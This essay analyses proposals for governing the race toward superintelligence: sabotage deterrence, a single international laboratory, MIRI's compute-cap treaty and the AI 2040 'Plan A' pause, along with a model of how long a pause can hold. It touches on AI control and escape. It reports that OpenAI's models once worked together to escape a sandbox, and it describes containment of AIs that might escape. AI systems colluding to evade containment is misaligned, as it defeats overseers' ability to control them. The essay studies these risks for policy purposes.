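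Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25% chance of working as described. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that failed deterrence could be more dangerous than making no threat.

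### Why a race for dominance invites attack

Katzke and Futerman begin with two assumptions that Americans use to justify racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both are true, China and Russia have as much reason to fear an American project as the United States has to fear a Chinese one.

They conclude that the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what was coming, could not see it, or expected to win the race themselves. If the rivals did not understand, the United States would have nobody to race. If the rivals expected to win, the race would be so close that the leader had no time for safety. Better secrecy does not solve the problem, because rivals who could no longer keep up by stealing research would have more reason to attack.

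The risk of losing control also grows. A superintelligence would probably have to improve very quickly to overpower every other country's forces and AI systems, which would leave its developer little time to work out how to control it. An AI able to defeat a superpower's military could also defeat the state that built it.

*The Manhattan Trap* includes an example of a government that cares only about survival. It sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds. Now suppose that building also carries a chance w of an equally disastrous war. The chance of disaster from building becomes

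1 − 0.9(1 − w),

which exceeds 20% once w is above about 11%. A fairly modest risk of preventive attack is thus enough to reverse the decision, assuming that restraint carries no such risk of its own.

Katzke and Futerman infer that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, and that imperfect verification would be enough. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is at least 11% confident that its rival will. But in their other example, before they add the risk of war, the government would need to be more than 90% confident. How good verification must be therefore depends on the risks of war and of losing control, neither of which they estimate.

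The deterrence argument is a serious problem for any state that hopes to become the sole developer by winning the race. The sole-developer argument's fourth premise, that the loser cannot retaliate, applies only after the winner has finished building. Until then, its rivals still have missiles and its data centres are exposed to attack. The more decisive its lead would be, the stronger their reason to attack. If the lead would be easy to undo, they have less reason to attack, but winning would not give the state a monopoly.

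A bid to become the sole developer might escape sabotage if takeoff were so fast that rivals had no time to respond. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and act, and could still be fast enough to produce a decisive lead. The threat of sabotage is a weaker objection to a joint laboratory if its members include every state able and willing to attack it.

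### When the prize is too large to deter

Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) argue that high stakes can weaken deterrence rather than strengthen it. If superintelligence brings permanent security and the alternative is subjugation, a state may accept almost any risk to get it.

Suppose a state gains W if its bid succeeds, loses K if sabotage stops it, and gets nothing if it holds back. If its chance of finishing despite sabotage is q, the bid is worthwhile when qW is greater than (1 − q)K, or

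q > K/(W + K).

If failure would do a tenth as much harm to a state as victory would do good, a 9% chance of finishing is enough to make the project worthwhile. The state would need a 90% chance only if failure would do nine times as much harm as victory would do good. It would accept even lower odds if it expected its rival to win should it hold back.

Rehman and colleagues note that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so K is close to zero and the state may as well try. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something beyond the project, such as its wider economy or its armed forces. The MIRI essay warns that this would make uncontrolled escalation much more likely.

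Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose slower, safer methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings. They doubt any state would persist against such a response.

Fear of the technology itself may deter governments more than fear of attack. As the payoffs for two developers showed, a government that sees a high enough risk of losing control of its AI gains nothing by finishing first, so no threat is needed to stop it. If a government sees almost no such risk, its rivals would have to rely on force.

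Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy for a leader in the AI race that refuses to be deterred. It could promise massive retaliation for any attack, protect its data centres and make its progress hard for rivals to assess. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it keeps open the possibility of outright victory. The leader would be most vulnerable at the start, because protecting and hiding a project takes time, and rivals who saw the work begin would have a reason to strike before it was finished.

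RAND researchers have since recommended protecting data centres for a different purpose. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each avoids falling far behind and makes its own projects harder to destroy. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without facing retaliation. In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller placed a similar emphasis on resilience, combined with new means of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

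Mazarr's comparison works only if protected data centres are like missile submarines. A submarine that survives an attack can retaliate but cannot remove the enemy's ability to retaliate, whereas a data centre that survives might produce an AI that can. Mazarr thinks this unlikely, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, protection would reassure both sides. If progress is sudden, or one government expects it to be, the same protection could look like preparation for a breakout.

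## Proposals for one developer, and for none

Deterrence by sabotage would leave every rival free to keep trying. Other writers want governments to end the race by treaty. Some would license a single international developer and close the rest, while others would let nobody build superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe.

### One legal laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty that would create one highly secure laboratory and give it the sole right to do advanced AI research. Nobody else could train a model using more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in a training run. Below that level, companies could keep building narrow systems for jobs such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud.

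Governments would order cloud-computing companies, which rent out data centres, to block larger runs. These companies already track the size of the runs they host, so this would add little expense. But it would not stop a state that had its own data centres. MAGIC's members would also keep a directory of AI chips, and would refuse to export chips, chip designs or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. They would have to verify one another's enforcement. The proposal leaves open how, and sets aside whether states would ever agree.

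Hausenloy and colleagues give two reasons for wanting one developer. The first is that an AI might improve rapidly during training, so testing it afterwards could come too late, and overseers must be able to stop a run partway through. The second is that competition favours less cautious developers, because a system with more computing power and a direct connection to the internet is more capable and easier to sell. MAGIC would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and try to reproduce their abilities in designs that researchers understand. It would move on to more capable models only after showing that these were safe.

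The need to stop a run partway through is a reason to have overseers inside every laboratory, but they could work in five laboratories as well as in one. The cost of safety is a better reason to have a single developer, but the relief from competition comes from the ban on all other developers. *Taking control* (2023), another presentation of the MAGIC plan, credits the "global compute cap" with keeping the consortium out of a race. Miotti, one of MAGIC's three authors, also proposed the cap separately in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The main provision of this draft treaty is a ban on AI development above an agreed amount of computing, and it leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations.

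A sole developer would also have secrets worth stealing. If MAGIC found a way to match an existing model's abilities while relying on a much smaller neural network that nobody fully understands, that would be a gain for safety, but Hausenloy and colleagues warn that anyone who applied the same technique to the largest networks could make them far more capable. They propose isolating MAGIC's computers from the internet and barring its scientists from similar work after they leave. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that large projects can keep secrets. The project kept its secrets from the public, but Soviet spies inside it passed bomb designs to Moscow.

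### A ban first, a laboratory later

*A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes three phases. In the first, countries pass laws and set up institutions that should stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international institutions stop geopolitical rivalry or rogue projects from making those controls collapse. In the third, researchers develop the science needed to keep very powerful AI under human control.

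In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes the plan as sending all frontier development through a single international body, backed by outright prohibitions. He would support it, but thinks it needs even more political will than his own proposal, which combines limits on computing with legal liability and graduated safety standards.

One prohibition in *A Narrow Path* would stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. A reader of the forum post announcing the plan called this too burdensome, and was told that the rule covered only systems "found" by mathematical optimisation, which excluded most software. Another comment pointed out that optimisation also produces ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. The rule is broad because the plan is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement by anyone, including companies with no interest in superintelligence.

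The plan's stated reason for international control is that a coordinated response is less dangerous than one imposed by a single power. This is a reason to involve many governments, but it doesn't show that they should have only one laboratory. The order of the phases also matters for the sole-developer argument, because national bans come first and governments would have to enforce them for some time without the international institutions that are supposed to make the prohibition stable.

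### Less monitoring under a monopoly

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager make a different case for one developer. They compare several arrangements, including "Verifiable Limits", where states and firms keep developing AI but accept limits that inspectors verify, and an "International Monopoly", where one international body controls the most advanced work.

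Inspectors enforcing limits have to find out what each state is doing with its computers and whether a particular training run is permitted. Under a monopoly, other parties would not have enough computing power to build transformative AI, so nobody would need to supervise their training runs. The monopoly might control the supply of advanced chips and keep its training methods secret. Data analysis and even coding could continue around the world, provided nobody could build the most powerful systems without the monopoly's help.

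Emery-Xu and colleagues also think that a cap could make racing worse. If AI has large economies of scale, the leaders would normally pull away until followers gave up and nobody had much reason to cut corners. A cap would hold many competitors close together, each just short of a major advance, which might maximise the chance that one of them cheats. The temptation to cheat is strong if the cap holds developers a few weeks short of a decisive advance, but much weaker if it holds them all years away.

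Their historical objection is harder to answer. They find no clear case of major powers agreeing to limit the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The great powers gave up biological weapons when they already had nuclear ones, which were more useful. The United States accepted limits on missile defence while it worked badly, and left the treaty once the technology began to look viable. But no international monopoly over a weapon has existed either, and the 1946 attempt to create one failed. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to choose. They consider a club of AI powers that keeps the technology from spreading the most feasible arrangement, though they think it would not be enough if members still had reasons to cut corners to compete with one another.

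### A few months to slow down

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher there, tentatively supports a project led by the United States and other democracies. He wants it to have "at least a short-term monopoly" on AGI, but doesn't ask for a permanent one.

MacAskill's reason is that an intelligence explosion would be so fast that a three-month lead can be worth years of ordinary research. A developer that paused for three months to study a worrying result would lose that entire lead to a rival three months behind. A developer with no close rival could pause repeatedly, and he thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. Such a developer could also delay the most dangerous uses of AI while it developed safer ones, and would find it easier to protect its model weights from theft.

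Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Non-members that also stopped such training would get cheap access to its AI, a share of its returns and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. This threat would be serious because the founding members would include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry.

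The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. If training runs kept growing at the recent rate of about 4.5 times a year, outsiders would need about nine months to match a run three times larger and eighteen months to match one ten times larger. The project could pause for roughly that long even if its ban failed and its lead depended on computing power alone. MacAskill admits that the extra spending would bring AGI sooner, but says he would gladly accept that in return for more control over how it is developed.

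This is a good argument for having a lead when the dangerous period begins, but the plan may not provide one over China, the rival that matters most. China would be welcome to join but would not be a founding member, and MacAskill lists the lower chance of including it as a drawback that could lead to racing or conflict. If China stayed out and kept training models, the present race would continue, with more allies and money on the American side.

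He also assumes that somebody will go through an intelligence explosion fairly soon. A cap that prevented the explosion would make the pauses unnecessary. People who think such a cap can last only a few years have more reason to want a single careful developer ready when it ends.

### Several laboratories under one ban

In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued for several cooperating laboratories, so that no single failure would be fatal. Hausenloy and colleagues cite him in discussing an alternative form of MAGIC that would be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. They expect varied approaches to speed up safety research, but think the network would be harder to secure and control.

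The benefit of having several laboratories depends on the kind of failure. If each has an independent 20% chance of finding a way to make advanced AI safe, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 67%. A single laboratory could run five teams, but its management might favour the same mistaken idea in all of them.

Now suppose each laboratory has a 10% chance of losing control of an AI, and that the others have a chance c of containing the accident. A sole laboratory has nobody to contain its accidents, so its risk of catastrophe is 10%. With five, the risk is

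1 − (1 − 0.1(1 − c))^5

| Chance that the others contain an accident | Risk of catastrophe with five laboratories |
|---|---|
| 0% | 41% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 5% |

When risks are small, five laboratories are safer than one only if they can contain about four accidents in five, and a network of nine would need to contain about eight in nine. In general, n laboratories must contain a share of roughly 1 − 1/n. Bengio's case is therefore strong for failures of judgement and for accidents that another well-equipped laboratory can contain, but weak for accidents that happen too fast for that.

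His network would still rely on a ban against outsiders. But several laboratories could work inside the network without racing, provided they shared results and none could act alone. If that is possible, preventing a race requires a common authority over the developers but doesn't require reducing them to one.

### A treaty under which nobody builds

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would not exempt any laboratory. Their draft comes from MIRI, which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. They reject the alternative of a joint global project because nobody, including international bodies, knows how to align such an AI with human values.

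The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. Scher and his colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause on others, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

The draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
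| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Holding more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances general AI or undermines verification | Forbidden |

In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the institute's team also bans post-training, the later stages that refine a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP.

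The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. An H100, Nvidia's specialised AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, and a training run might get half of that in practice. Sixteen hidden H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the monitored range in two weeks but would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. With 1,600 hidden H100s, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take two weeks. So the coalition would have to find nearly all the large collections of chips that already exist, as well as track new chips from the factory.

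Scher and colleagues would use sales records, electricity consumption, informers, surprise inspections and intelligence agencies to find the chips. They reject voluntary declarations because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Once the chips are in monitored buildings, inspectors would check whether their owners are running existing models or training new ones. The inspectors would need constant physical access at first, though better verification technology might later reduce that need.

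### Why the cap is so low

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is below what developers have already used. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could repeat those training runs.

The limit is low partly because no one knows where the danger begins, and Scher and colleagues think that setting it too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. Better algorithms also let a training run at the limit achieve more. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and the treaty took effect two years from now, such a run would match one using nine times as much compute today, more than twice what R1 used.

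They also want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments must control its use wherever a copy might run, which would be far more intrusive than controlling training. If the model could do AI research, it might also find algorithms that made up for the missing chips.

Even a low ceiling may give the parties less time than they want. A country that openly abandoned the treaty would still have its data centres and could begin a large training run at once. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. Scher and his colleagues chose to keep them so that people could continue using today's AI, much as the 2015 nuclear deal left Iran with working centrifuges. Protection against an open breakout therefore depends on the other parties' willingness to act. Scher and his colleagues list diplomacy, sanctions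 and, if these fail, other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project.

### Why the treaty restricts research

The same threefold yearly improvement would undermine the limit on chips. After one year, about five H100s could match a cluster equivalent to 16 H100s today, and after two years, fewer than two could. MIRI puts the capacity of one H100 at three to ten times that of most home computers. A home computer could do the work of today's 16-chip cluster after roughly three and a half to five years, and the coalition would then have to inspect people's homes or give up the limit.

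A sudden discovery could be worse because it would give less warning. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing as two years of ordinary progress.

Computing caps alone would not stop this research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and calculated how many of them a researcher could have developed under various caps. Even a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. New innovations like the other half would still weaken the treaty year by year.

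The draft therefore restricts the research too. *Article VIII* of a related draft treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, lists what this could cover: better methods for building frontier models, ways of training them on scattered or consumer hardware, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and advances in making AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and his colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. According to *Article IX* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget.

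The restrictions on research are the least convincing part of the plan. Work on better algorithms is harder to detect than a data centre, which uses a great deal of electricity, because it may need only a few people and a handful of legal chips. More people could also contribute as AI systems became better research assistants, and the treaty leaves today's systems in use. Scher and his colleagues also dislike restricting research, but their calculations show why a halt meant to last for decades would need to do so.

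### Whoever can enforce a monopoly can enforce a cap

MAGIC and the MIRI draft have opposite aims, yet both forbid ordinary developers to exceed 10^24 FLOP.

| | MAGIC | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for ordinary developers | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips | A directory, with export controls | Large clusters only in monitored sites |
| Response to better algorithms | Lower the limit | Restrict the research |
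| Developers exempt from the limit | One | None |

MAGIC would place every other developer in the world under a shared cap. Any company or state could work up to the limit, and the plan relies on none of them secretly exceeding it. If such a cap cannot last, as the sole-developer argument holds, MAGIC's monopoly cannot last either. If MAGIC's members can find and stop every dangerous project except their own, they could also stop their own, which would leave them one fewer project to deal with.

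The monopoly still needs the enforcement that the argument calls impossible, which is a serious problem for the sixth premise, that a sole developer removes the problem instead of moving it. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that a monopoly and a cap might both require tracking chips. Their claim that a monopoly needs less intrusive monitoring holds if the monopoly takes all large concentrations of chips away from everyone else. But MAGIC leaves ordinary cloud companies in business, so somebody must still check what their customers are training. A treaty that allowed nobody to keep such concentrations could be just as simple to monitor, as a ban on all uranium mining would have been in 1946.

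Better algorithms are also a problem for a monopoly, and Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the compute limit over time. At the same threefold annual rate, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP within five years, a level the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored today. If MAGIC's own discoveries leaked, the limit could have to fall faster. A complete halt would avoid such leaks because there would be no frontier laboratory.

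Governments able to enforce either ban might be willing to enforce only one. The United States might help enforce a ban that exempted a project like MacAskill's, which would have half its data centres on American soil, but refuse to enforce one that also stopped American research. China might have the opposite preference. A cap may therefore not be as easy politically as a monopoly. But because both need the same enforcement, anyone who rejects a cap as technically unenforceable cannot rely on a monopoly instead.

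Some proposals combine a single developer with a ban on all developers. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would allow very high-risk AI only in a joint international laboratory and forbid extreme-risk AI to everyone until adequate safety measures exist. Scher and colleagues suggest that creating a cautious, globally monitored project could be one condition for ending the halt they propose.

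### What a working frontier laboratory adds

A defender of the monopoly can reply that some developers will evade any ban, and that a laboratory at the frontier limits the damage when they do. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the laboratory's head start might be large enough to deter cheating without any threat of punishment, since nobody would fund a secret project that could never catch up.

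If the legal developer is g years ahead and a secret project moves at a fraction s of normal speed, the legal developer can stop for g/s years before the secret project catches up. With a two-year lead and a secret project at half speed, it can stop for four years. If the ban on chips slows the secret project to a tenth of normal speed, it can stop for twenty years.

A good ban protects a cap in the same way. If everyone stops two years short of the dangerous level, a cheat working at a tenth of normal speed also needs twenty years to reach it. The monopolist's advantage is that an undetected cheat finishes second instead of first. This helps protect against a rival that wants to dominate the world, but only while the monopolist keeps its lead.

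The insurance also doesn't protect against accidents or terrorism. A secret project two years behind the frontier could still lose control of a dangerous AI or help someone make a pathogen. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that if even modest AI can help rogue groups make powerful biological weapons, the world would need some form of global verification even with a monopoly at the frontier.

A working laboratory can also give countries a reason not to cheat. MAGIC would begin with scientific and medical discoveries, which it could share with every member at almost no extra cost, and MacAskill's project would offer cheap AI and a share of its returns. Suppose a state receives benefits worth b for complying, gains a further w if it cheats without being caught, and loses everything if it is caught, which happens with probability d. Cheating pays when

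(1 − d)w > db

If undetected cheating is worth nine times the benefits, the chance of detection must reach 90% to deter it. Doubling the benefits lowers this to 82%. If the benefits are worth as much as undetected cheating, a 50% chance is enough. Generous benefits can make up for fairly poor inspection, but they do nothing if inspectors never catch anyone, because cheaters then keep the benefits too.

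A cap could also offer benefits. The MIRI draft keeps today's AI in use and makes exceptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. A frontier laboratory could offer more, and its discoveries would become more valuable each year, while a frozen technology would eventually stop yielding new ones. This is the best reason for preferring one developer to none, provided the laboratory can make its work safe. If it cannot, its work would lead to the disaster that the halt is meant to prevent, whatever benefits it provided first.

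The remaining reply is that one site is easier to watch than many. Inspectors could concentrate on a single campus, and any large training run elsewhere would be a violation, whatever its purpose. States could build the laboratory somewhere exposed, so that any major power could destroy it if the others misused it. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* goes further, proposing to give every participating nation significant means to monitor and halt dangerous AI projects anywhere.

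This reply is persuasive against a cap that lets five companies work just below a dangerous level. Inspectors at five sites would have to judge whether each run was slightly too large or each new method slightly too capable, and a company could cross the line by mistake. The reply fails against a halt, because no frontier site would be legal and inspectors would not have to distinguish permitted frontier work from prohibited work.

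A single site has one advantage over a halt. MAGIC would hire many of the world's best AI researchers and know where they were working. The MIRI draft would leave thousands of people with skills they could no longer legally use at the frontier, and a government planning to cheat could recruit them. The consultants of 1946 had a similar worry about an agency that only policed. A halt could reduce the danger by paying these people to work on safety and inspection, much as Western governments found civilian work for Soviet weapons scientists after 1991. Some would probably still prefer to build frontier systems.

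## AI 2040: Plan A and how long a pause can hold

Governments could also let several companies keep working under a shared limit and raise that limit as safety research advances. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed plan for this, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

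Plan A rejects a sole developer. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says that a monopoly on AI or control by a few companies would be terrible. His plan needs several developers to stay under a cap for more than ten years, which is impossible if the sole-developer argument is right.

### Several companies under one ceiling

In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. Each country regulates its own companies and can see what the other's are doing. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the scenario, explains the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models, in data centres that both governments audit. All of them must stay under one capability ceiling, which the two governments raise together. This ceiling rises well above today's models, whereas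 MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training runs as large as some that companies have already done.

In "AI 2040: Plan A", governments pause AI development in 2035, when AI is about as capable as top human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on how to make more capable ones safe. They work in data centres designed to stop them from escaping, because nobody yet knows whether to trust them. Development resumes in 2040, or later if the safety problem remains unsolved.

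Alexander explains that the plan keeps moving because agreements between rivals tend to fall apart, and one that stood still for fifty years would probably collapse before anyone had used the time. Somebody may also be building a dangerous AI on hidden chips, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train one on so little hardware that inspectors can't find it.

Companies would have to publish almost everything about how they train their models. Kokotajlo wants this partly so that outsiders can spot unsafe practices and partly so that other companies and countries can catch up. The two governments would also limit AI-driven economic growth. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise ninefold in ten years.

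### Tracing the chips

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. As in MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to audited sites and use sales records to help find existing ones. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

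The 1.5% is near the pessimistic end of the team's range. *Additional research for Plan A*, as quoted by a reader, estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating. The middle estimate is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s.

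That is far above the threshold in MIRI's draft, which would monitor any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s. Running at half their peak speed, 1.5 million H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 22 minutes. Plan A therefore tolerates hidden projects that MIRI would consider disastrous. It relies on dangerous AI being far enough away that even a project of this size would need years to build it.

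A member of the team writes, in a reply on the forum copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading laboratories had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the legal expert-level AIs for its research, because inspectors would be watching how people used them. The team puts the chance that such a project reaches expert level undetected before 2040 at about 10%, and the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then at about 50%. So the team considers political failure, which also ended the Iran nuclear deal, about five times as likely as successful secret cheating.

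*Additional research for Plan A* also reports that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and still have "substantial uncertainty". Such projects become more worrying if the deal starts late, when AI is already speeding up AI research. The team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of being adopted, and Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15% even if it were adopted.

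The longest technical dispute is about algorithms. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to find a learning method so efficient that modest hardware can run a superhuman AI, and wants to restrict what they may publish. Another reader answers that if American and Chinese officials kept such a method to themselves, each government could still run it without the other knowing. This is a good objection to secrecy, but publication isn't safe either, since every hidden project could use a published method. Plan A would limit improvements in algorithms and rely on adding chips for most progress, because a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre.

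There is also a danger that AIs will escape human control, which counting chips would not prevent. One reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that millions of genius-level AIs would stay under human control for years, however closely people watched them. Plan A would have AIs from different companies and countries monitor one another and would make it very slow to copy a model out of its data centre. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models worked together to escape a sandbox, so the companies would need much better containment than they have now.

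### What happens to the new chips if the deal fails

Adding chips makes the deal easier to police but its collapse more dangerous. Kokotajlo says that by the time a deal broke down, the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when the deal began. A race that started then would be much faster than the one the deal had prevented. Tom Davidson calls this buildup of computing power "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*.

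Davidson thinks how much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it faster could hardly make matters worse. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, and the risk was only 10%, the stored-up chips could create a new danger. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that a defector could immediately use all the algorithms that companies had published and governments had banned. More companies and countries could also start their own explosions.

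Plan A's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, in which the countries would build new data centres where their rivals could destroy them. If the deal collapsed, both sides would return to roughly the computing power they had before it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. He says the proposal treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though they would bargain for their own interests. He also doubts that vulnerable data centres would make the arrangement stable.

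His doubt seems justified. A government able to destroy its rival's data centres could threaten to do so in a dispute that had nothing to do with AI, and the threat would grow more powerful as the data centres became more valuable to the economy. Destroying chips would also leave the banned algorithms intact. A Lightcone employee who worked on the scenario would rather restrict computing power heavily and let algorithms improve, which he thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That would leave much less potential for a sudden jump in AI capabilities if the pause failed.

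Other critics doubt that the plan is politically feasible. Semafor compared it to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside personal interest and greed. Alexander argues that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is behind. But several commentators in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* expect China to refuse any deal that keeps it behind, and one expects America to insist on staying ahead. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that in Plan A's own failure scenarios, the monitoring works but regulators defer to companies, or officials approve AIs they should have rejected. The same could happen under a sole developer, and no rival would be able to object.

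### Why a leader that stops is not caught at once

A pause lasts only as long as each side can respond in time if the other cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how the time available to respond changes during a pause. His model has a leading country and a follower, and the follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research at speed a, and it learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month.

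Suppose the leader stops when the gap is G. The follower's own research continues at the same speed, but diffusion slows down as there is less left to learn. The follower catches up after

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a.

u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If u is 4, diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress. The next table applies the formula to a follower that is six months behind and had been keeping pace with the leader.

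| Share of progress from diffusion | Time to catch a leader that stops |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months |
| 50% | 8 months |
| 80% | 12 months |
| 90% | 15 months |

Gan takes the six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and works backwards to estimate how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. In his full model, where AI speeds up research, that share is 81% at first. Nobody has measured it, so Gan infers it from two judgements.

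During an agreed pause, both countries stop capability research but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research needs four times as much computing power to go twice as fast. After a year, a follower that cheated could therefore do its own research at twice the original speed. In the simple formula, this cuts u from 4 to 2 and the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8. Gan's full model gives a catch-up time of 8.6 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. The capability gap stays the same throughout, so a government that watched only its lead would not notice that the catch-up time had shortened.

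Catch-up time plays the same role here as breakout time did in the Iran deal. Gan calculates the response window as catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme, which he sets at zero in his main example.

In his simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% if they first pause together for a year and do safety research, and 7% if they pause for two years. These figures assume that once one country finishes, the other's AI is no longer dangerous. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe with a two-year pause is 79%.

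### How much monitoring each side will pay for

Gan then asks whether both countries would accept enough monitoring to prevent cheating. He uses the same four payoffs as in the game between two developers. In his example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both keep (C), 3.2 from a successful breakout (T), 1.0 from a race (R) and 0.6 from waiting while the rival advances (S).

These numbers come from simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1 and control of the future another 4, which the countries share equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

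Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, because T is larger than C. Now suppose inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month. Their chance of doing so within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they succeed, the other country restarts and both get R. If they fail, the cheat gets T. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

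In the example ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A shorter window requires more monitoring, because inspectors have less time to make their discovery.

Monitoring costs each country ηm, where η is 27 in the example. A country will pay no more than it gains from having a pause instead of a race, which is C − R, or 1.5. An agreement can therefore hold only if

ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η.

With these numbers, the window must be at least 6.89 months. The table shows what happens as the pause continues.

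| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Most each side will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
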